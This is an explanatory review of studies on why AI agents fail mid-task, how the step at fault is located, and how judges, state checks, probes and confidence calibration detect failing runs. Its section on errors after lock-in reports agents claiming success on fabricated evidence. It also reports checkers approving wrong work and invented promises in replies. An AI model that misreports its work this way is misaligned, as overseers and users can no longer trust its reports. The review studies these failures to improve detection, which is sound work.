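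They marked three moments in each failed run. The decisive error is the mistake that determined the failure, which need not be the agent's first. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never returned to a correct path. The symptom is the first observable sign that something was wrong, if there was one. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the symptom at about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The symptom therefore appeared nine or ten steps after the decisive error, and typically after lock-in.

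The median time between error and lock-in was one step, although the two medians above are about five steps apart. Both figures can be right because the time varied widely between runs. About 39% of decisive errors locked in immediately, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Lock-in means only that no recovery followed, so "recoverable" is a judgement made in hindsight.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had succeeded. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory and saw no error until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the directory was not a repository.

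Zhao and colleagues classed 58% of decisive errors as misuse of information that the agent had or could easily have obtained, and 33% as lack of knowledge or skill. External obstacles and a few unclassified cases made up the rest. The largest single cause, at 31%, was acting on an unverified assumption. This agrees well with Wang and colleagues' figure of 42% for bad decisions made with adequate information, even though the tasks, models and annotators differed.

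### Why it is hard to name the step at fault

Developers would like a tool that identifies which step to fix in a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to test such tools. Human annotators labelled the decisive step in each run, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Wang and colleagues' starting point matched this labelled step in only 40 of 88 runs, and was within one step of it in 52. In 37 runs their starting point was earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the agent merely acted on it at the labelled step. In 11 it was later, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different one caused the failure. Some runs may have no single decisive step. In at least 26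 of the 95, a second, independent fault also led to the failure, so the run might still have failed if only one had been corrected.

When Who&When appeared, the best method found the exact step 14.2% of the time. The highest accuracies so far come from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*. Their method first maps which steps use the results of which earlier steps. It then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects, and asks a model to choose. They compared it with earlier methods on Who&When and on 300 runs from its successor, Who&When Pro, with the open model GLM-5.2 doing the reading in every case:

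| Exact step named correctly | Who&When | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt containing the whole run | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Best earlier method | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

Accuracy depends more on the benchmark than on the method. A single prompt does far better on the newer benchmark than DeFA does on the older one. This is partly because accuracy falls as runs get longer. On the longest Who&When runs (33 to 130 steps), DeFA was right only 17.2% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent gain from using bigger models when it simply asked them for the failing step.

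Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) created the 12,326 failed runs in the newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, by replaying successful runs up to some step and injecting an error there. They kept a case only if the injected error made the run fail, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This labels the error much more reliably than a person reading a log can, but injected errors may be easier to recognise than the ones agents make on their own.

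In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) ran a simple word-based classifier, which looked at each step alone, on the part of Who&When Pro that uses a household text game. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found it in 59%. In those runs, the agent's written reasoning also stops at the injected error. Models trained on the labels scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning after the error.

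Models without that training lost at most nine points, so DeFA, which only prompts its models, probably doesn't rely on where the reasoning stops. But its 80.3% accuracy is for planted errors in mostly short runs. On a third benchmark, which mixes planted and natural failures, the one-step classifier scored 66% on planted failures and 20% on natural ones, while GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both (48% and 55%). The natural failures come mostly from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the classifier's drop.

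Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used an experiment instead of a reader's judgement to locate failures. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, reconstructed the state of the files at many points in each run, and let the agent continue repeatedly from those points, for about 331 continuations per run. They estimate the agent's chance of success at a given step, which they call *V*, as the share of continuations from that step that succeed.

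A failed run starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the drops along the way must add up to that rate:

Σ (*V* before the step − *V* after the step) = usual success rate

If the agent normally solves a task half the time and *V* falls from 0.4 to 0.1 at step 9, that step accounts for 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, of the loss. In 17 of the 47 runs, one drop accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the agent's chances fell gradually over many steps, so no single step could reasonably be called the faulty one.

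Shen and colleagues then asked four OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run. *V* did not drop at 66% of the steps the models named, and only 7 of their 188 answers picked the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did little better, as *V* did not drop at five of the ten steps tested from the annotator's labels.

The labelled steps could still contain mistakes despite that result. *V* compares each action with what this agent would do on average, so a habitual mistake does not lower *V* when the agent makes it. An agent that misreads the same file on every attempt, and still solves the task 40% of the time, has a *V* of 0.4 both before and after the misreading. The two GPT-6 models reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, but this is not strong evidence against them, because Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful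 runs. A step can be a mistake without being the point where the run was lost, and a developer who wants to improve the agent needs to know about habitual mistakes as well.

In simulations, even the experiment's full procedure picked the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time, because each *V* is an estimate from a few dozen attempts. It is more reliable at finding a point of no return, after which the agent's chance of success is below 15% with 95% confidence. This point came a median of six steps after the largest drop, which came 28% of the way through the run. Three quite different methods therefore suggest that trouble starts in roughly the first quarter of a run.

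### Final answers that no agent produced

Sometimes the step at fault is not an agent's. While reading the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw the model provider's content filter reject a request from the orchestrator. The orchestrator then crashed, and the harness printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. They searched the text of all 184 Who&When runs and found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these, the harness supplied the answer. This is the study's firmest result because the search did not involve a model's judgement.

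Who&When attributes 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, mostly the web surfer. The web surfer may well have made a mistake earlier in the run, but correcting it would not have prevented the crash. These runs make up about 14% of the benchmark, so every accuracy reported on it, including DeFA's, partly measures agreement with doubtful labels.

Errors can also come from the task itself. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents a system for distinguishing defective tasks from agent errors in software benchmarks. The best version could run the code and tests as well as reading the log, and its verdicts agreed with human ones almost as closely as people's verdicts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.83 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Anyone judging an agent by its failures should first exclude those caused by the harness or the task.

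### How an error survives

An error often lasts because the agent writes down an assumption and later reads it as a fact. Magentic-One's agents share a list of facts and a plan. Once a guess enters that list, nothing marks it as a guess. The orchestrator bases an instruction on it, another agent carries out the instruction, and the result seems to confirm that the work is going well. Wang and colleagues found wrong information retained and reused in 74 of the 95 runs, with a median of five recorded links between fault and failure. Tools can also make a false fact look correct. Some agents passed a placeholder, such as the words "your Google Maps API key" in place of a real key, to a tool that then reported success.

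A single misread message can do the same in a system with one agent. In a run described by Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to create a shared directory and tried to use sudo, a program that grants administrator rights. The command failed with the message that sudo was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, built the directory elsewhere and carefully checked the access rules on the wrong copy. That copy was in the administrator's own home directory, which suggests that the agent already had full rights and did not need sudo.

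Loops arise when an agent changes its action but keeps the belief behind it. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress record that can detect repetition, and it did so in a number of runs. The new plans that followed changed the next action and left the wrong belief in place, so the loop came back in a different form. Zhao and colleagues' breakdown of what agents mainly did after lock-in shows how expensive this is:

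| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem wasted the most steps, even though they had detected that something was wrong. Agents fabricated success at some point in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. In these runs, the false claims were mostly a consequence of failure rather than its cause.

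A bad plan may never produce an error message. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes plans that cannot reach their goal even if the agent carries out every step correctly. For example, an agent may search the web and receive valid pages each time but never find the evidence needed to answer the question. Each step passes its own check, so nothing prompts the agent to check whether the plan was feasible. The researchers had three agents with different records of the run score candidate plans, and they favoured plans whose scores varied little between agents. This raised success rates by 9.75% on average across six benchmarks, which suggests that choosing plans more carefully prevents some of these failures. The review *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 runs which found that a vague plan may be worse than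 none.

Text already in the agent's context can also make later failure more likely, even if nothing outside the agent has changed. Shen and colleagues' experiment gives unusually direct evidence. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and focused on the wrong part of the program. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it. Searching changes no files, and the agent had used only one step of its allowance, so what it had just written and read must account for nearly all of the drop. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in success rate came no later than the agent's first edit. The experiment measures the chance of final success, so it does not show how many further errors the first one caused.

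Agents sometimes miss the evidence, but they can also read it correctly and still choose the wrong action. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested models on 19,663 situations from agent tasks. For each situation, the models chose the next action and separately answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked. In 85% of the cases where GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong action, it answered all the factual questions correctly. This fits the 19 runs in which an agent acknowledged the contrary evidence and carried on.

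The 85% should be compared with the 94% of situations in which GPT-6.1 Sol answered every question correctly, because most of its errors of any kind would fall there. Misreading a situation roughly tripled the risk of a wrong action, from about 10% to 30%, but it was rare enough that most wrong actions happened without it. The questions may not have covered every fact that mattered, and the models picked from a list of actions instead of working through a whole task.

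### Do agents correct errors when they look again?

Agents correct many errors without prompting. In 71% of successful runs, they repaired at least one mistake. Successful repairs took a median of five steps, compared with twelve for failed repairs. Before lock-in, agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones, although signals appeared in nearly the same share of both. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the first signal in a failed run often arrived after lock-in, when a response no longer counted.

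It is much less clear whether *telling* an agent to look again helps. None of these studies interrupted failing agents, asked half of them to check their work and compared the results. Shen and colleagues could have made this comparison with their continuations, but they added nothing to the agent's history.

Indirect evidence suggests that a general reminder would do little. Li, Krishnan and Padman gave models the correct answers to the factual questions before asking for an action. On situations from existing benchmarks, this added at most 7 percentage points for all but two systems. In the household game, telling one fast commercial model its next sub-goal added 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5. Agents seem to need more help deciding what to do about the evidence than understanding it. Even a specific complaint from the user does not always lead to a quick repair, as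 the misdirected pull request showed.

Who checks the work may also matter. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a checker with the same information as the worker added little. In their own annotations, an independent judge that read the unused evidence would have reached 74% of the failures, more than any other control they considered. That figure is an opinion based on logs, since nobody reran the systems with such a judge.

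Restarting an agent without its history sometimes works better than letting it continue. Shen and colleagues took 30 failed runs in which a restart looked worthwhile and restarted the agent 240 times, giving each new attempt only the number of steps the original run had left. The new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. A restart resets the files as well as the context, but these restarts came at step 7 on average, when the agent had usually changed little. Most of the gain therefore probably came from removing the earlier reasoning from the agent's context.

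## What detects a failing run better than the agent's own word?

In many failed runs, the log already contains evidence of the error, or the agent could get it with one more query, but the agent does not act on it. Developers can use a separate detector to look for that evidence. The table lists five kinds, starting with those that need no access to the model's internals.

| Detector | What it observes | When it works | Main cost | What it cannot see |
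|---|---|---|---|---|
| State checks and tests | Files, databases or apps after the work | After a step or at the end | Writing a check for each task | Anything the check leaves out |
| A second model | The log, or only the final reply | During or after the run | Extra model calls | Faults that leave no trace in the text it reads |
| Repeated runs | Several attempts at one task | Before anyone accepts a result | Several times the normal price | Mistakes the agent makes every time |
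| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities for the words it wrote | Mostly afterwards | Past runs with known outcomes | Errors the model writes with confidence |
| Activation probes | Numbers inside the model as it processes text | During the run | The same, plus access to the model's weights | Anything those numbers do not encode |

### Checking the resulting state

A state check examines what the agent left behind, such as database rows or the result of running a program's tests, and ignores what the agent said. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which presents software environments for testing agents that use computers, human annotators judged 120 completed runs. Two automatic evaluators scored the same runs with the same checklists. A program that read the exact state of the application matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while a language model that read the log matched it on 95. The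 model could see only part of each screen and had to infer the rest.

A rigid check can also be wrong. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an agent that had to create a routine in an app. The database was the same before and after the run, so a check that expected a change would have reported a failure, although the log showed that the agent had succeeded. In another case, the agent created a duplicate event by mistake and added a session to it. Every call succeeded, so a judge reading only the log could have accepted the run, but the database showed that the real event had not changed. The researchers therefore gave a language model both the log and the database check results.

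Writing a separate check for every task takes a lot of work, some of which a language model can do. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a verifier that inspects the application before writing its checks and can return no verdict. The paper compares it with a model judge and with checks that a model generated without inspecting the application. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the verifier accepted 7.7% of failed runs, against 15.4% for the judge and 16.9% for the other generated checks. On OSWorld, which uses desktop tasks, the figures were 13.9%, 27.9% and 25.9% respectively. The verifier gave no verdict on about a fifth of the runs, and these counted as rejections, which partly explains its low rates. On OSWorld it also accepted fewer of the real successes than the other generated checks did (71% against 78%).

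Agents can also check their own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents working on command-line tasks tried to verify more than 99% of their finished solutions. When a check flagged an error, the error was real 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they found. An agent that has misunderstood a task will probably write a test based on the same misunderstanding, so its wrong solution will pass.

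### A second model that reads the run

When nobody has written a state check, a second model can judge the run by reading the log for mistakes. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests this on 400 runs of a simulated customer-support desk, made up of 100 correct runs and 300 copies of them with one fault injected into each. Comparing each copy with its original shows whether a judge noticed the fault or would have flagged the run anyway. Paired discrimination is the rate at which a judge flags faulty runs minus the rate at which it flags correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that cannot tell the two versions apart.

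| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules, no language model | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, final reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Same model, majority of three step-by-step verdicts | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

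The smallest model flagged the most faults, but only because it flagged nearly everything. The judge that saw only the reply also raised false alarms. Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged, as when the agent refunded the correct amount but skipped the required eligibility check. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct originals exactly as often.

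The step-by-step judge caught every fault of those four types, but it was poor at comparing the reply with the log. Some replies contained an invented promise, such as a claim, with no basis in the log, to have cancelled a subscription. Of the four such sentences Mohammadi used, the judge caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 cases. Judges also tend to accept a confident closing message, so a false claim in the final reply needs a separate check.

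The step-by-step judge did much worse on natural faults than on injected ones. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model operate the support desk itself in 60 runs, and the fixed rules and an outcome check marked 13 of them as faulty. The judge flagged only six of those 13, and four of the other 47. The seven it missed had all stopped early with a reply that sounded like a solution.

Using a stronger model does not necessarily fix a badly designed judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares its own Universal Verifier with two earlier judges on two sets of runs. The Universal Verifier's agreement with human verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.64 on one set and 0.58 on the other, while WebJudge, the better of the earlier judges, scored 0.44 and 0.26. Switching the earlier judges to GPT-5.2 improved them only modestly.

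### False alarms when failures are rare

Three-quarters of Mohammadi's runs were faulty, which is far more than most operators would tolerate. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty. The judge that reads only the reply catches 61.3% of them, or about 31. It also flags 33% of the 950 correct runs, or about 314. The share of its alarms that are real is

31 ÷ (31 + 314) = 0.09

so a reviewer would open about eleven runs to find each real fault. The runs without an alarm still include 19 faulty ones, or about 3%. An alarm has therefore raised the chance of a fault from 5% to 9%, and the absence of an alarm has lowered it to 3%. If half of all runs were faulty, the same judge's alarms would be right 65% of the time.

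The step-by-step judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 50 of every 1,000 runs were faulty, that rate would produce about 34 false alarms alongside 43 real ones, and only about 55% of alarms would be right. For nine in ten alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5% or lower. Showing this at the same confidence level would take roughly 740 correct runs with no false alarms.

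### When the checker shares the agent's model

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 16%. If they miss the same errors, together they still miss 40%. Mohammadi's majority vote was close to the second case. It raised the judging time from 10 to 30 seconds per run without a measurable gain. Of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, all three verdicts had missed 32.

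Models also seem more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), every model judged the same unlabelled set of wrong answers from six models to questions about medical images. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the study adjusted for how readily each model accepted wrong answers in general and how hard each error was to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions.

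A different model isn't always a better checker, though. In the mathematics study, Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three models tested this way, and it marked nearly everything as correct, whoever had written it. The operator of a very strong agent may have to choose between a checker with the same blind spots and one too weak to follow the work. Both studies concern single answers, so they don't show how large the effect is for agents that can use tools to check.

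A checker built on the agent's own model can still be useful if it has new evidence or a narrower job. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four possible advantages: the checker can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, concentrate on one claim, look up a source the agent never consulted, and use a list of checks learned from past failures. The bug-finding reviews of coding agents' patches relied only on concentrating on one claim, with mixed results.

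The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied suggest that what a checker looks at is very important. In several of those runs, verifying agents approved wrong work, and each needed different evidence to catch the error. One needed to know where a supposed fact came from, another needed to know the state of the environment, and a third needed to check whether the task was the one the user had set. A different model reading the same text would have lacked that evidence too.

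### Agreement between repeated runs

Another way to detect a doubtful result is to run the agent several times on the same task and check whether it does the same thing each time. This requires neither a written check nor access to the model's internals. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, estimates that this costs roughly five to ten times as much as a single attempt. The method also requires a copy of the environment, because repeating a payment task on a live system would send the payment twice.

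Repeated attempts at a task should be compared by the tools the agent called rather than by the wording of its replies. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) scored 1,140 runs of agents that call several tools in sequence. When repeated attempts used almost the same sequence of tools, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% of the other runs. Whether the agents passed the same arguments to those tools did not predict success. The final replies almost never matched word for word, even when the tool calls did.

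Consistency and correctness go together partly because agents tend to show both on easy tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by four models and counts a model as consistent on a question if its attempts followed at most two distinct sequences of actions. On easy questions, the Gemini model was 16.5 points more accurate when it was consistent, but consistency made no difference for Claude. On hard questions, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were wrong. Repeated runs are therefore poor at exposing mistakes an agent makes every time, such as misreading the same file.

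### Acting on stated doubt

Sampling a single step several times takes less compute than repeating the whole run. Agentic Uncertainty Quantification (AUQ), which Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026, does this only when the agent says it is unsure, so it still depends on the agent's self-report to decide when to reconsider a step.

At each step, the agent states its next action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the reasons for any doubt. The harness keeps all three in the agent's memory, so later steps can take earlier doubts into account. If the confidence is below a threshold, usually set between 0.8 and 1, the agent does not carry out the action. The harness shows it its own stated concerns, asks it to address them, and collects three new proposals. It then scores each proposed action *a*:

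score(*a*) = (1 ÷ 3) × sum of the confidences of the proposals that chose *a*

If two proposals are to open a drawer, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the third is to leave the room, with a confidence of 0.95, opening the drawer wins by 0.57 to 0.32. A score can reach 0.8 only if all three proposals agree, since two fully confident ones give just 0.67. When the best score is below the threshold and the agent has been working from only its last few steps, the harness loads the full history and repeats the procedure.

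| Method | Success, ALFWorld | Success, WebShop | ECE of last confidence, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.31 |
| Sampling and voting | 69.5% | 37.1% | 0.19 |
| Memory of doubts only | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.11 |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.21 |
| Both (AUQ) | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.17 |

Keeping doubts in memory improved calibration but barely changed the success rate, while reflection accounted for most of the extra successes. Ordinary sampling and voting achieved more than half of the full gain on both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' figures for tasks gained and lost on ALFWorld are consistent with 20 tasks fixed and five broken out of 140, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. A threshold of about 0.9 gave the best balance, and raising it to 0.95 used far more resources for little benefit.

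AUQ cannot catch a mistake that the agent makes confidently, because nothing triggers the reflection. Reflection also often raised confidence more in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded, which Zhang and colleagues call the "Delusion Gap". They suggest that reflection sometimes makes an agent overconfident in a hallucinated plan. An operator who checks confidence after reflection may therefore miss doubts that were justified.

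### Token probabilities and Holistic Trajectory Calibration

The probabilities of an agent's tokens (words or parts of words) can reveal hesitation that the agent doesn't mention. Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), the method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, turns the token probabilities of a whole run into 48 numbers and learns from past runs which of those numbers predict success.

Within each step, HTC calculates the average confidence in the tokens and several measures of how it varies between them. One is the spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Another compares the highest value with the mean. HTC then summarises how these quantities behave over the run:

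| Family | Number | What the features measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Changes in confidence between steps and between tokens, such as the largest fall and the difference between the first and last steps |
| Position | 14 | Seven measures at the first step and the same seven at the last |
| Stability | 10 | The mean and standard deviation, across all steps, of five within-step measures |
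| Structure | 5 | The number of steps and how many tokens each contained |

By the published definitions, four of the 48 are duplicates, because "spread" and "volatility" have the same formula.

A logistic model combines the features into a probability of success:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b))

Each *x* is a feature, and training fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to runs with known outcomes. With only a few hundred runs per benchmark, the model could easily fit chance patterns in the data, so training also penalises large weights, which is called regularisation. HTC-Full penalises the squares of the weights and keeps all 48 features. HTC-Reduced penalises their absolute values, which sets many weights to zero. On average it kept about eight features on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 23 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science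 questions.

The reduced version gave these results:

| Benchmark | Type of task | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Factual questions | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
| StrategyQA | Questions that need implicit reasoning | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 |
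| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | Specialist knowledge | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| GAIA | Planning and tool use | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.656, and HTC reduced this to 0.031, the lowest of the eight. AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. HTC's probabilities were accurate on average but distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers. An operator could use them to estimate how many of 500 answers are right, but not to choose which ones to trust. If one answer in ten is right, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.644 accepting the highest-scoring tenth would raise the share of right answers to only about one in five.

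HTC's good calibration depended on training with labelled runs of the same task or a similar one. When HTC was trained on MMLU-Pro and applied to Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC stayed the same at 0.645, so the features ranked answers equally well, but ECE rose to 0.504. The calibrator had not been fitted to the agent's low success rate on the harder exam, which can be estimated only from labelled runs of that exam. Transfer between similar tasks worked much better. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA had a slightly lower ECE on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself.

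The researchers also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. It was better calibrated than one trained on GAIA's own 165 tasks (ECE 0.118 against 0.142) but worse at ranking (AUROC 0.647 against 0.686). With the seven training benchmarks pooled, the full set of features reached an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any single benchmark. The five structure features alone reached 0.783. Hard and easy benchmarks probably produce runs of different lengths, so some of that score may come from recognising the benchmark.

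Seven of the eight benchmarks test question answering, although the agents could search the web and write code. GAIA, the only one built around long tasks with several tools, had the worst ECE and Brier score. None of the eight measures whether HTC can detect a wrong change to a database or a misdirected message. The version tested needs the complete run, so it can help someone decide whether to accept a result but cannot stop a run partway through. Calculating the features takes less than 10 milliseconds but requires token probabilities, which many providers do not expose.

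### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an outcome from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Some probes, such as those in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), use the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the answer will be right before the model has written any of it. Only someone who can run the model's weights can use such a probe, so customers of most commercial models can't.

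Probes on agents have so far mostly detected hard tasks rather than failing attempts. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied two open models that had each attempted the same 500 software tasks ten times. They replayed runs through the models and trained simple probes on the activations after one, three, five and ten turns. When they compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC averaged 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, where chance is 0.5. For the first model, they had enough data to rule out an AUROC above about 0.55.

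The probes worked, since they could identify almost perfectly which code repository the agent was working on. But three simple measures of how much text the run had produced predicted failure across all tasks better than the probes did, much as the step-number baseline beat some agents' stated confidence. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) also reports that probes failed to predict whether a run was correct, with scores between 0.34 and 0.56. In that study, the agent usually got a question right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten, so there was little for the probes to detect between attempts at the same question. Both studies used linear probes, and more complex ones might find more.

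Monitors that read the log as the agent works have the same weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failure early. Its AUROC pooled across tasks was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, which can only reflect the task. When they compared runs of the same task, its AUROC over the first five steps was between 0.45 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

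The signal grows as a run goes on and is stronger for weak agents. With older Llama models, the study's log-based predictor improved from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Across 17 models on another benchmark, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but below 0.5 for the two strongest. Those models differ in many other ways, but the pattern suggests that the early steps of a strong agent's failed attempts look much like those of its successful ones.

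The researchers then used recorded runs to estimate how accurate a monitor would have to be at turn five for stopping doubtful runs to increase the number of tasks solved within a fixed token budget. In the setting they studied most closely, it needed a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. The threshold reflects only the computation saved by stopping a run, so a less accurate monitor might still be worth using where a failing run can do serious damage.

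## Can an agent be trained to know when it will fail?

The easiest way for an agent to warn of failure is to state its confidence, but without special training that confidence is often badly wrong. Several groups have tried to improve it through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer or action and becomes more likely to repeat those that score highly. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, regardless of confidence, so a lucky guess scores as well as a justified answer.

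### Why honest probabilities earn the most

Suppose an agent states a probability of success *c*, and the outcome *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then receives a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², which is one minus its contribution to the Brier score. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *c*)²] + (1 − *p*) × [1 − *c*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

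Only the last term depends on what the agent says, and it is zero when *c* = *p*. An agent with a 30% chance of success gets an average reward of 0.79 by saying 0.3, and 0.43 by saying 0.9. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest probability is always the single best answer. The similar reward 1 − |*c* − *Y*| is not proper, because the same agent would average 0.58 by saying 0.3 and 0.70 by saying 0.

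Here *p* is the chance of success given what the agent has read so far. An agent that cannot tell which tasks are more likely to succeed should therefore always state its overall success rate, but it earns more reward if it learns to tell. If half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%, always stating 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.75, while stating 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second earns 0.91.

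### From single answers to whole runs

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to single answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA questions, many with some of the evidence removed, and rewarded it for correctness minus the squared error of its confidence. When rewarded only for correctness, the model reached 63.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is what a model that always claims to be certain would score. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1%, ECE 0.03 and AUROC 0.69.

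Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A separate classifier, trained to judge the ordinarily trained model's answers, did nearly as well on these questions as the model trained with the reward, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66.

A grader can mark a single answer immediately, but a step in a long task often has no clear right or wrong. In October 2026, Hathidara used the outcome of the whole run instead. The training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), already has the agent attempt each task several times so that it can compare each attempt with the group average. Each attempt ends in success or failure, and that result becomes the label for every step in it. At each step the agent writes an action and its probability that the run will succeed. In live training,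 the step is then reinforced according to

(success − group's average success) + (step reward − group's average step reward)

The first part trains the agent to do the task. The second trains it to forecast, because the step reward is mainly the scoring rule above.

### Training on recorded runs

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and the text adventure games in TextWorld. The agent read each run up to some step, proposed an action and stated its confidence. Its actions were not carried out, so the recorded result supplied the label. The table gives AUROC on runs held back from training.

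| Predictor of success | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy before training | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

On ALFWorld and TextWorld, step number and output length alone predict success better than trained confidence does. After adjustment for both, trained confidence still helps predict success, while untrained confidence does about as well as chance. The WebShop figures look best but are the least certain, because they are based on only about 20 successes.

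The near-chance starting point exaggerates the gain, because the untrained model often omitted its confidence and Hathidara counted each omission as 0.5. On WebShop, only 8% of its replies contained a usable confidence score. On ALFWorld, the scores it did give had an AUROC of 0.61, so part of the improvement came from teaching the model to give a score at all.

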